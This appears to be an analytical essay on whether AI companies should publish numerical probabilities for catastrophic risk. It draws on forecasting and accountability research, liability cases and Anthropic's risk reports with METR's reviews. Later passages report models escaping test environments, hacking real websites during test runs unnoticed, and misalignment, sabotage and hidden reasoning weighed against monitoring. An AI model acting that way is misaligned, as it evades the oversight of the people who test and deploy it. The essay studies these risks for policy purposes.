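*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), a much larger study, found the opposite bias. It collected 63,130 judgements from 1,894 military officers and civilian officials at four defence colleges. When they gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 58% of the time. 96% of them would have scored better if they had been less certain about every answer.

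The Canadian analysts were writing reports on a region they knew well, while the officials were answering a survey from intuition. That probably explains much of the difference between the two results, and it suggests that an AI company should trust its staff's quick guesses less than estimates from a careful process. Two minutes of training made the officials significantly less overconfident.

The officials were overconfident whether they answered in words or in numbers. This complicates an earlier result. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports experiments with 407 national security officials and 3,017 people recruited online. Participants who had to give their estimates as numbers were more overconfident than those who used words, and the effect was strongest among the least accurate. Numbers may therefore make overconfidence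 worse, but it remains when people use words instead.

Overconfidence is dangerous in an estimate of catastrophic risk because it pushes low probabilities too low. Suppose a company's staff say they are 99% sure that a safeguard works, but safeguards they describe this way work only 90% of the time. The chance of failure is then ten times what they reported. A company could check for overconfidence by comparing staff forecasts with results on questions it can answer within weeks, such as whether outside testers will get past a particular filter.

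Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser also tested whether numbers mislead decision-makers, a worry they called the "illusions-of-rigor" argument. If a figure makes a guess look scientific, decision-makers might approve risky actions too readily or stop looking for more evidence.

In the experiments, people who read numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions than those who read words, and more open to gathering further information. One possible reason is that people find it harder to overlook the chance of failure when it is stated as a number. Kennedy might have noticed it in 1961 if he had been told "a 30% chance". Executives deciding whether to release a model might respond in the same way, but the participants were answering a survey and had no money at stake.

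### What happens to a forecaster's reputation?

A forecaster who calls an event unlikely may still lose credibility if it happens. Jenkins, Harris and Lark studied this in *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, using a story about a volcano. In the story, an expert said either that lava was "unlikely" to travel 3.5 kilometres or that there was a "20% likelihood" that it would. The 291 participants rated the expert's knowledge and trustworthiness before and after learning that the lava had gone that far.

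Ratings fell in every group, but they fell most for the expert who had said "unlikely" and least for the one who had said "20% likelihood". An expert who gave both the word and the number lost more credibility than one who gave only the number, especially when the word came first. The loss was significantly larger for "unlikely (20% likelihood)" than for "20% likelihood". Printing ranges in brackets after words helps people understand a forecast, but it may not protect the forecaster's credibility.

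In a second experiment, with 243 people and stories about a flood or a forest fire, a range of 10–30% protected the expert about as well as a figure of 20%. A third, with 246 people, found no clear difference between wide and narrow ranges. These results could somewhat reassure AI companies, since any honest estimate they gave would have to be a range. None of the three experiments found that numbers did clearly better or worse than words on practical decisions, such as whether to evacuate or how much to pay for insurance.

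The same researchers had reported in *Maintaining Credibility When Communicating Uncertainty* that the choice between words and numbers made no difference to credibility before people knew the outcome. So numbers had an advantage only after the unlikely event had happened.

Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, tested what happens when the outcome matches the forecast. In their first experiment, 258 people read about a financial adviser who predicted whether a company's shares would rise sharply. When the adviser gave a low probability and the shares rose, the adviser again kept more credibility by using numbers than by using words. When the shares fell, as the forecast suggested, the adviser earned more credibility for saying "unlikely" than for saying "about a 20% chance". For high probabilities, the format made no difference.

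Their explanation is that "unlikely" also works as advice. An adviser who calls a rise in the share price "unlikely" seems to be recommending against buying, and gets credit or blame for that recommendation. A second experiment supported this explanation: words conveyed the implied advice more clearly than the probability, while numbers conveyed the probability more clearly than the advice. Similarly, a company that calls severe misalignment "very unlikely" may also be telling readers not to worry about it, whatever probability it has in mind.

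These results suggest that a company describing the risk of a rare catastrophe would protect its reputation better with words than with a number in almost every year. If the yearly chance is 1 in 1,000, a company that calls it "very unlikely" will appear to have been right in 999 years out of 1,000. A number would protect its reputation better only in the year the catastrophe happened, when the catastrophe itself would cause the company much worse problems than the wording of its forecast. But the experiments tested a 20% chance of events like floods, and nobody knows whether people would judge a company's wording the same way after thousands of deaths.

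### When 1 in 20 and 1 in 10,000 are both "remote"

Suppose a company estimates the yearly chance that its model will contribute to an attack killing 100,000 people, and reports it as "remote". The lowest British band, up to about 5%, includes both of these estimates:

| | 1 in 20 a year | 1 in 10,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| British term | Remote chance | Remote chance |
| Chance of at least one attack in ten years | 40% | 0.1% |
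| Expected deaths per year | 5,000 | 10 |

These risks should be treated differently, but even a reader who knew the official definition perfectly could not tell them apart. Printing the range beside the word, which worked best in the experiments, would therefore not be enough.

Other scales have similar gaps. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* describes them as typically symmetrical, with five to nine steps. The climate panel has a separate term for chances below 1%, "exceptionally unlikely", but it covers both 1 in 200 and 1 in a million. Symmetry makes sense if being wrong about a 3% chance matters about as much as being wrong about a 97% chance. A scale for catastrophic risk could instead have a separate band for each factor of ten.

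Adding more words for very low probabilities would probably not work on its own. People tend to overestimate the probabilities such words describe, according to the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*. European drug leaflets use "rare" for side effects that affect between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 patients. But *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a review of health studies, found that people took "rare" to mean about 10% on average, at least 100 times too high. Wintle and colleagues suggest reserving some words for chances below 5% or even 1%, but warn that readers may struggle to remember more than seven categories.

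A company could avoid the problem by writing "1 in 10,000 a year". The experiments support using a number in a limit, because a limit is meant to make clear to everyone what the company has promised. They are much weaker evidence that the company's staff could tell whether the risk was 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000.

Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, which tries to forecast mass killings, that precision had improved accuracy most for very rare events. In the tournament, that benefit depended on the forecasters' skill. When Friedman and colleagues rounded superforecasters' estimates of up to 14% to the middle of that range, the scores became 86% worse on average. For forecasters as a whole, the same rounding slightly improved the median score, which suggests that many people's very low estimates were too low.

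The Brier score is also a poor test of tiny probabilities because it depends on the difference between two numbers rather than their ratio. If the true chance of an event is 1 in 10,000, a forecaster who says 1 in 1,000 loses, on average,

(0.001 − 0.0001)² = 0.00000081

compared with one who gives the right answer. Saying 51% when the true chance is 50% costs 0.0001, more than 100 times as much, although few decisions would depend on it. A logarithmic score, which depends on ratios, puts the tenfold error first, at about three times the cost of the other. Researchers who wanted to find people with a talent for estimating very small risks would need a score of that kind, as well as thousands of rare events with known outcomes.

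Readers have trouble with tiny numbers too. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful* (2001), Howard Kunreuther, Nathan Novemsky and Daniel Kahneman told different groups that the yearly risk of death from a chemical plant was 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million. The groups rated the plant as about equally dangerous, and people began to tell such risks apart only when they had detailed comparisons with other risks. An AI company could offer a comparison with a hundred-year flood, which has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year. A catastrophe with a 1 in 20 yearly chance is five times as likely as that flood, and one with a 1 in 10,000 chance is one-hundredth as likely.

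## Do people and organisations avoid numbers to avoid blame?

One reason for a company not to publish a figure like 1 in 10,000 is that many readers struggle with it. Another is that somebody may later use it against the company. Psychologists define accountability as the expectation of having to justify your judgements to other people, and they have spent decades testing how this expectation changes those judgements.

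### When does having to answer for a judgement improve it?

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed the experiments and concluded that accountability makes people think more carefully only under narrow conditions. Before forming an opinion, people have to learn that they will need to explain themselves. Their audience should be well informed, care about accuracy, and have a good reason to ask how they reached their conclusion. It also helps if they don't know the audience's views.

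When people know their audience's opinion, they tend to move towards it, which saves them the effort of working out their own. If they have already committed themselves, they look for reasons why they were right. *Do the Right Thing* describes an experiment in which staff from several advertising agencies held a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Staff who had to answer for their views sometimes stressed whatever the people they answered to would find acceptable, rather than the most accurate information.

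*Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) lists other harmful effects of accountability. People who expect to justify themselves may stick with a failing project because they have already spent money on it. They may also become more reluctant to bet on unknown odds, so someone choosing between Ellsberg's two urns in front of an audience would prefer the one with the known mixture even more strongly.

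By these standards, people who assess risk inside an AI company work in poor conditions for self-criticism. They usually know that their executives hope to release the model, and the company has spent heavily on it before they begin. An outside reviewer might prompt more self-criticism, especially if the company named the reviewer before the assessment started.

### Judged on the method or on the result

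Early experiments suggested that people make better judgments when they have to justify their method (process accountability) than when they are judged only on the result (outcome accountability). In 1996 Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates asked people to judge strangers' attitudes and state how sure they were. Participants who expected to explain their method gave better-calibrated probabilities, meaning that answers they called 80% likely were right closer to 80% of the time. Those held accountable only for accuracy did no better than people who weren't held accountable at all.

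In three studies, reported in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011), de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga found this advantage only in simple tasks, where each clue adds its own amount to the answer. Answering for the method did not help with complex tasks, where the meaning of one clue depends on another. Assessing catastrophic AI risk is closer to a complex task, since a model's skill in biology matters far more if its safeguards are weak. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* reports no benefit at all from answering for the method.

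The Good Judgment Project ran a much longer test in the last year of its forecasting tournament. For ten months, volunteers made forecasts on as many as 137 questions about world events. The researchers randomly assigned them to groups scored on accuracy, on method or on an equal mixture of the two. Half of the method score came from habits such as updating forecasts often, and half from other forecasters' ratings of the volunteers' written reasons.

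| What the group answered for | Average Brier score of its combined forecasts |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.28 |
| Accuracy and method | 0.30 |
| Method | 0.33 |

This version of the Brier score runs from 0 to 2, and lower is better. The accuracy group did best, and its lead over the method group grew during the year. The gap was modest, at 0.23 standard deviations, and it was smaller when the researchers compared individuals instead of combined forecasts. A group that was not held accountable for anything scored 0.41, but the researchers had recruited its members differently and had not trained them, so the comparison with this group is weaker.

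Volunteers who were held accountable for their method wrote more convincing explanations than those held accountable for accuracy. Readers changed their own forecasts 10.6% of the time after seeing an explanation from the method group, compared with 8.2% for the accuracy group. But when readers changed their forecasts, the forecasts improved by about the same amount whichever group the writer belonged to.

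This result matters for AI policy because California and the EU mostly require companies to follow a process. A company that gets better at explaining may persuade more reviewers even if its risk estimates are no more accurate.

Judging companies on outcomes would work badly for catastrophes, though. The forecasters learned the answer to about three questions a month, while a company might wait centuries. Tetlock and Mellers use a simple model from economics to show why employees dislike such arrangements. The value of someone's work, y, is the sum of effort, a, and luck, e. The person's pay, w, is a salary, s, plus a bonus at rate b:

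y = a + e, and w = s + b × y.

People prefer a fixed salary more strongly when their results depend more on luck. If a catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, whether an executive's safety record looks good depends almost entirely on luck. Executives therefore have an honest reason to prefer being judged on their methods rather than their results.

People can also manipulate outcome measures. Managers at the food company H. J. Heinz earned bonuses only if profits rose every year, so they shifted the timing of shipments to produce steady growth. An AI company could similarly raise its forecasting score by choosing easy questions. According to *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (2015), most organisations combine process and outcome accountability, and in the tournament combining them reduced accuracy only slightly.

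### From one mistake to its opposite

Criticism can change the kind of mistakes an organisation makes without reducing them. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, critics blamed American intelligence agencies for failing to connect scattered pieces of evidence, and after the invasion of Iraq, for connecting too many. *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) calls this pattern "accountability ping-pong". An agency that has missed a threat starts to issue warnings more readily and gets a reputation for false alarms. It then demands stronger evidence before warning anyone, until it misses another threat.

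A hypothetical example shows why this doesn't help. Analysts study 100 countries whose governments are about to fall and 100 whose governments are stable. They rate the signs of trouble in each country. The ratings of the two groups form overlapping bell curves whose centres are one standard deviation apart. The analysts issue a warning whenever a country's rating passes a chosen level.

| Level needed for a warning | Collapses missed | False alarms | Total mistakes |
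|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | 69 | 76 |
| Middle | 31 | 31 | 62 |
| High | 69 | 7 | 76 |

An agency that moves between the low and high levels makes fewer mistakes of one kind but more of the other. To make fewer of both, its analysts would need better evidence or better ways of using it.

Tetlock and Mellers expect organisations that are unfairly criticised to set up offices that look accountable but achieve little, and to obscure their track records so that critics have less to attack. They base this on earlier sociology and did not measure it. If they are right, an organisation that expects unfair criticism has a reason not to write down probabilities, because those would become part of its record.

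### A number can turn out to be wrong

The political scientist R. Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that politicians usually care more about avoiding blame than about claiming credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. In *The Blame Game* (2011), Christopher Hood, who had studied England's hospital targets, described how officials protect themselves from blame. They may hand a decision to somebody else, for example, or follow a standard procedure so that nobody has to defend a personal judgement.

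If a company calls a risk "low" and a disaster follows, it can argue about what "low" meant. It would have less room to argue if it had written "1 in 10,000", because critics could compare a definite figure with what happened. In experiments, however, forecasters who used numbers lost less credibility after an unlikely event than those who used words.

A company that publishes a risk estimate is more likely to be embarrassed by a conflicting estimate than by a disaster. If it puts the risk at 1 in 50,000, an outside analyst might put it at 1 in 500. Or the company's own estimate might rise to 1 in 5,000 the next year, and it would have to explain why the risk had become ten times as high. If it had written "low" both times, nobody outside would know that its estimate had changed.

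### A number can end up in court

In *Corporate risk analysis* (2000), the economist Kip Viscusi tested whether jurors punish companies for calculating risks. He gave 489 jury-eligible people a story about fatal accidents caused by a car's electrical system. The manufacturer could have prevented ten expected deaths by spending $40 million ($4 million per life) on a better design, but had chosen not to. Courts had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation. Participants decided whether to add punitive damages, which punish a company rather than compensate its victims.

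Different groups read different accounts of how the company had made its decision. Viscusi (2002) tried two more versions in a follow-up with another 206 people.

| What the company had done | Favoured punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| Made no calculation | 85% | $1 million |
| Valued each life at $800,000, as the courts had | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Valued each life at $3 million, as the safety regulator did | No lower | $10 million |
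| Made a calculation but didn't use it (sequel) | 89% | $3 million |
| Explained that such calculations had improved safety elsewhere (sequel) | 76% | $1 million |

The company that followed the regulator's method received the largest penalty. Viscusi suggests that jurors took its $3 million figure as a starting point and felt they had to exceed it. Explaining the purpose of the calculation reduced the award to the level for a company that had calculated nothing, so even in the best case a company gained almost nothing by calculating.

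Viscusi attributed the results to hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once it has happened. MacCoun doubted this in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, because every participant knew about the deaths and only the company's reasoning differed. He suggested that people may disagree with economists about what is blameworthy. If so, they would object to a company that worked out how many people would die and went ahead, even if its calculations were sound.

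Real juries may behave differently. Vidmar (2004), in *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform*, criticised a programme of mock-jury research in which Viscusi took part. Exxon had paid for much of the programme and cited it while appealing against a punitive award of about $5 billion over the Exxon Valdez oil spill. Vidmar objected that the simulated trials were very short and left out much of what a defendant would say in court. He and a colleague had counted only about 23 punitive awards a year in Florida between 1989 and 1998. Just over 7% of these, or fewer than two a year, concerned faulty products.

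### What the Ford memorandum said

A famous corporate risk calculation appears in a Ford memorandum from the 1970s. The Ford Pinto was a small car whose fuel tank could catch fire when another vehicle hit it from behind. In the popular account, Ford calculated that it was cheaper to pay burn victims than to spend $11 a car on making the Pinto safer. The memorandum compared costs of $137.5 million with benefits of about $50 million, using a value of $200,000 for each death. A California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages to Richard Grimshaw, who was seriously injured in a burning Pinto when he was 13. The court later reduced this to $3.5 million.

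*The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), by the law professor Gary Schwartz, corrected much of the story. According to a summary in the trade magazine WardsAuto, Schwartz found that the memorandum dealt with American vehicles in general. It concerned fires after rollovers rather than rear-end crashes and did not discuss compensation claims. Ford wrote it for federal regulators and put a value on human life because the regulators did.

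The arithmetic supports Schwartz on the number of vehicles. At $11 each, $137.5 million would pay for changes to 12.5 million vehicles, whereas the later recall of Pintos and a sister model covered 1.4 million, according to *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005).

These corrections do not show that the Pinto was safe. *Polishing up the Pinto* reproduces Schwartz's figures, in which the Pinto had 7.0 fatal accidents with fire per million cars each year, slightly fewer than the 7.3 for small cars in general. But for fatal fires after rear-end crashes, the Pinto's rate was 2.74, compared with 2.24 for other small cars. Schwartz thought this second comparison was hard to interpret, partly because it included the Volkswagen Beetle, which had its engine in the back and its fuel tank elsewhere.

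The true story is more worrying than the popular one for a company deciding whether to write down a risk estimate. Ford prepared its figures for a regulator, and they concerned a different kind of crash, but the public still took them as proof that the company had put profits before lives. If an AI company gave a regulator an estimate with every caveat attached, critics might quote only the number.

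General Motors had a similar memorandum from 1973, which calculated that preventing fires after crashes was worth $2.20 per new car. The engineer who wrote it warned that nobody could really put a value on human life. The memorandum played a central role in a lawsuit over a Chevrolet Malibu fire that severely burned six people. In 1999 the jury ordered GM to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages, which GM later got reduced to about $1 billion. One juror told reporters, "We're just like numbers, I feel, to them."

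Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, argues that carmakers learned from verdicts like this one not to calculate whether reducing a risk is worth the cost. His main example is GM's delay in recalling cars with a faulty ignition switch, which the company linked to 13 deaths. GM commissioned an investigation, and Viscusi found no mention in its 315-page report of any study that weighed the danger against the cost of a repair. GM had also told employees to avoid words such as "defect", "dangerous" and even "safety" in their documents.

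At the government's value of $9.1 million per life, 13 deaths come to $118 million, more than the $100 million GM estimated in 2007 that a recall would cost. This calculation would have favoured the recall, though it uses a death toll that GM could not have known in advance. If fear of juries stopped GM from making such a calculation, that fear may have led to deaths. But Viscusi concedes that nobody has established a causal link between the lawsuits and GM's habits, and GM's list banned alarming words rather than numbers.

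### A number puts a price on lives

Philip Tetlock's research on taboo trade-offs helps explain the jurors' anger. In a taboo trade-off, someone weighs something people hold sacred, such as a child's life, against money. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Tetlock and four colleagues told people about a hospital director who could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a young boy or on the hospital's other needs. People thought worse of the director if he took a long time to decide, even when he chose to save the boy. When he instead had to choose between two boys who both needed a transplant, people thought better of him if he took a long time.

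People who react this way would, like the mock jurors, punish a carmaker for calculating carefully. The same research may explain why jurors awarded less in one version of Viscusi's story. In that version, the company said it had made other design changes that might save more lives for less money, so jurors could see a choice between some lives and others.

People could also see a limit on AI risk as putting a price on lives. If a limit allowed ten expected deaths a year, they would ask what the company was getting in return. Many would find the trade-off offensive if the answer was revenue. They might accept it more readily if it led to new medicines, although the people who benefited might not be the people at risk, and the company would still profit.

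A company that calls the risk "low" avoids this reaction, because its critics have no figure to multiply.

### When distrust leads experts to use numbers

The historian Theodore Porter argued nearly the opposite in *Trust in Numbers* (1995). In his view, experts adopt strict numerical methods when powerful outsiders distrust them, because a decision based on a calculation looks less like favouritism. Experts whose position is secure prefer their own judgement.

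In the 1850s British actuaries told Parliament that no fixed formula could replace their judgement about whether a life insurance company was sound. The US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and flood defences, had less freedom to rely on judgement. From 1936 American law required the benefits of federal flood projects to exceed their costs. Railways, electricity companies and rival agencies attacked the Corps's figures, and its methods for calculating costs and benefits became more detailed and uniform.

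Fear of blame can therefore push an organisation towards numbers as well as away from them, probably depending largely on who chose the method. If a project fails, engineers who followed a formula that Congress and other agencies accept can point to the formula, which is one of the defences Hood described. A company that invents its own method has nobody to share the blame with. Even an official method may persuade officials more than the public, since Viscusi's mock jurors gave the company no credit for using the regulator's value of life.

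AI companies now face more of the distrust that Porter described, after a year in which models escaped from test environments and developers paused their work. OpenAI's interest in safety cases and Anthropic's use of outside reviewers fit his theory, because both are meant to satisfy people who don't trust a company's own assurances. Neither has yet led to a published limit on the probability of catastrophe.

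The Corps could estimate the value of the crops and houses that a dam would protect, but no government has approved a method for calculating the probability of an AI catastrophe. A company that published a figure would therefore have to defend the figure and the method. On Porter's account, a regulator might get more numbers out of companies by publishing a standard method than by demanding them.

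### Fear of blame or honest doubt?

People who work at AI companies sometimes state probabilities. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of human extinction within a decade at above 10%, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026). Anthropic's safety policy contains no such figure.

Hubinger's estimate doesn't contradict Anthropic's documents. He was judging the danger from AI as a whole, including models not yet built, and he considered current models low-risk. Anthropic's Risk Reports assess its current models. He was also speaking for himself, so his figure doesn't commit the company to anything. Audience may matter too, because AI safety researchers often ask one another for such estimates, while a company also has to satisfy investors, customers and courts. Lerner and Tetlock's review suggests that people adjust what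 they say to the audience they expect.

Warnings without a number can also cause legal trouble. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, November 2026).

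The lawsuit gives company lawyers a new reason to advise against publishing a probability. It cannot explain why companies left probabilities out of the policies they wrote between 2023 and 2025. Leaving out numbers also seems to offer limited protection, since the plaintiffs found plenty of non-numerical statements to quote.

No direct evidence of motive seems to be public, such as an email in which a lawyer asked for a figure to be removed from a draft, or testimony from someone who was present at the discussions. Karnofsky's account of Anthropic comes closest, but he described pressure over findings that would trigger a pause, not over publishing a probability. The case that companies avoid numbers to avoid blame therefore relies on evidence of how forecasters, carmakers and mock jurors have behaved.

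The companies say they avoid numbers because nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably, and many independent experts also doubt that such estimates are reliable. Some of the companies' conduct supports this explanation, because they have published information that companies concerned only with avoiding blame would have withheld. Anthropic disclosed that it had missed a deadline and that its tests had flaws, and OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

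But honest doubt about the size of the risk explains some omissions better than others. It is a good reason not to publish a precise estimate, and a weaker reason not to publish a range, because a wide range would show the doubt. It is weaker still as a reason not to state a risk tolerance, since people can decide how much risk they would accept before they know how much they face. Fear of blame would more easily explain not stating a tolerance, but so would a sincere belief that a limit is pointless until somebody can measure the risk.

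A legal change proposed by Viscusi could help to separate these explanations. A company whose risk analysis follows the government's method would be able to use it in its defence, but plaintiffs would not be able to use it against the company. If companies had this protection and still gave no figures, fear of juries would no longer be a good explanation. California already exempts honest statements about catastrophic risk from the penalties in SB 53, and the largest developers' policies still state no probability. That is only weak evidence against the legal explanation, because the exemption would not stop a plaintiff in another case from showing the figure to a jury.

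## Can an outsider tell whether a worded threshold has been crossed?

AI companies have now had to apply their worded thresholds to real models. Outsiders who tried to follow those decisions had difficulty because the companies had not defined the words and kept much of the evidence private.

### Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity"

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy required stronger safeguards for any model that could "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. In May 2025, the company applied those safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without deciding whether the model had reached that threshold.

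When Anthropic replaced the policy, it described biological risk as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those results didn't show that the risk was high either, since answering questions about viruses is very different from growing one. Anthropic had supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

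The Active Site trial, whose results experts had tried to predict, produced an ambiguous result. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks similar to those needed to build a virus. Of those who could use AI models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. Two honest readers could disagree about whether this counts as significant help, because the range includes both a lower success rate with AI and one more than twice as high.

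Even with a numerical threshold, such as a doubling of novices' success rate, the result would have been inconclusive, because the range includes a twofold increase. But researchers could have used the number to calculate how many participants the next trial needed, which is impossible when the threshold is "significant" help.

Anthropic dealt with the ambiguity by applying the safeguards unless it could show that they were unnecessary. This is a sensible way to handle doubt when the safeguards are affordable, but Anthropic had also hoped that when a threshold was crossed, companies and governments could agree that a danger had arrived. A company that acts only as a precaution has, in Anthropic's words, "a weak external case" for asking anyone else to act.

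Outsiders could see that the safeguards were on, but not how well they worked. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal blog, Anthropic later disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had overlooked for eleven months. It then raised its rating of the risk from existing types of chemical and biological weapons, though not above "low".

### From "very low" to "low"

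In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4.6 model "very low but not negligible". In August it rated the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings "low". By then it was assessing newer models, including an unreleased one it called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* attributes the higher rating to recent cybersecurity incidents.

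In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz goes through the definitions in the August report. Anthropic defines misalignment and explains when it counts as known, severe or pervasive, but Mowshowitz's list has no entry for "low" or "very low". Readers can tell from the change of wording that Anthropic thinks the risk has risen, but not by how much. The change would fit a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000, or one from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100.

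The two ratings also cover different things. Anthropic's February report calls the category "Sabotage", which the company described as including harm from "more innocent mistakes" in high-stakes situations. The August category excludes honest mistakes. A narrower category should have a lower risk, other things being equal, so the risk may have increased more than the two labels indicate.

Anthropic's argument led to the conclusion that the risk was very low, but the company changed its description to "low" because it had become less certain. That one word combined likelihood and confidence, which American intelligence analysts have to state separately.

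There is a good case for raising the rating because of doubt, since even a small chance that an argument is flawed can add a lot of risk. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 100,000 when the argument is sound and 1 in 100 when it is flawed, raising the chance of a flaw from 1% to 5% more than quadruples the overall risk. Mowshowitz, who was sceptical of several of Anthropic's claims, agreed that this much uncertainty justified "low". But Anthropic gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much less sure of its argument it has become.

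### Likely, somewhat likely, very unlikely

In the August report, Anthropic defines risk as the total expected harm that its safeguards fail to prevent. It divides misalignment into three kinds: the kind it already knows about, unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour broadly, and unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. For each kind,

risk = chance that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of that harm not prevented.

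SaferAI used the same sort of calculation for ransomware, but it put a range of numbers on each factor, while the Anthropic report rates the factors in words in its main claims.

| Kind of misalignment | Does it exist? | Expected harm | Will safeguards prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes | "Low" | "Likely" |
| Unknown and pervasive | "Very unlikely" | No rating | "Somewhat likely" |
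| Unknown and context-dependent | No separate rating | "Low" | "Likely" |

A reader can't multiply "very unlikely" by "somewhat likely" without first turning the words into numbers. The reader could borrow the percentages that American intelligence agencies use, where "very unlikely" means 5–20% and "likely" means 55–80%. Pervasive misalignment, if "very unlikely", would then have a 5–20% chance of existing. If "somewhat likely" means the same as "likely", safeguards that are "somewhat likely" to work would fail 20–45% of the time. The chance that pervasive misalignment exists and gets past them would be between 1% (0.05 × 0.20) and 9% (0.20 × 0.45).

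How alarming that is depends on the missing factor, which is the chance that such misalignment would lead to a catastrophe. If it did so one time in ten, the overall chance of catastrophe would be between 1 in 1,000 and 9 in 1,000, but if it did so one time in 10,000, the overall chance would be between 1 and 9 in a million. Anthropic's ratings are compatible with both, though the company may well have a view on which is closer to the truth.

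Words like "likely" cause more trouble when an argument has several steps. Anthropic argues that its safeguards would probably prevent harm that is still reversible, because a misaligned model would likely make many attempts, many of these would likely happen where the company was watching, the company would likely notice at least one, and it would then likely stop the harm. If each of these four steps has an 80% chance, given the ones before, the chance that all of them hold is only 41%. At 55% each, the chance is 9%. For the whole chain to be "likely" on the American scale, each step would need a probability of at least 86%.

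Anthropic may have meant something higher than 86% by "likely", and it might prevent harm in ways that don't depend on this chain. But if it had given numbers, an outsider could have checked the multiplication without knowing anything about AI.

Mowshowitz especially doubted the third step. He pointed out that Anthropic's models had unintended access to the open internet in 141,006 test runs. Three of the incidents involved hacking real websites, and the company noticed only when trouble at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. Three incidents are too few to estimate a detection rate reliably, but they are a reason to ask what rate Anthropic had assumed.

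### What does it mean to agree with "low"?

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since 2025, usually with access to nonpublic material. It has agreed with the company's overall rating every time, but its opinion of the evidence has varied widely.

| Subject and date of METR's review | Anthropic's rating | METR's view of the rating | METR's view of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1, October 2025 | Very low | Agreed | Rigorous enough overall |
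| Sabotage by Opus 4.6, early 2026 | Very low but not negligible | Agreed | Several weak subclaims |
| Automated research, February 2026 report | Very low | Agreed | Inadequate |
| Misalignment, October 2026 | Low | Agreed, as a best guess | Far from adequate to rule out misalignment |
| Automated research, November 2026 | Low | Agreed | Consistent with a crossed warning threshold |

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the risk from Opus 4 and 4.1 as "low" in its summary and the risk from Opus 4 as "very low" in its conclusion. The reviewers evidently saw no important difference between the two terms. Less than a year later, a change from one term to the other was the main news in Anthropic's August report.

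METR had also asked Anthropic to be more precise in claiming that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on "complex" tasks, and suggested defining complexity by the length of the task. Outsiders could then test the claim by giving the model tasks of 30 minutes or three hours and seeing at what length it failed. Such reviews do improve the documents. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor issues and six significant ones, and the final version listed nine minor and three significant, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the others.

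METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February report, was much harsher. It found Anthropic's evidence inadequate because the company had relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating on that evidence alone. It agreed with the rating because its own tests and the lack of any public sign that the model could automate research supported it.

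METR said it would have been less confident that the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible" if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is reasonable evidence about the model, but a company can't have such evidence when it is deciding whether to release one.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines Anthropic's new "low" rating for misalignment. The three METR researchers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of the company's safeguards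 or training. They considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

Anthropic and METR therefore used the same word for different reasons, and they may have meant different levels of risk. One might have meant 1 in 100,000 and the other 1 in 1,000. Sherman Kent's colleagues had likewise agreed on "a serious possibility", but they gave different odds when he asked each of them. The reasons also affect how long the rating will last. Good safeguards might keep the risk low as models improve, but a rating based on limited abilities will lose its basis as those abilities grow.

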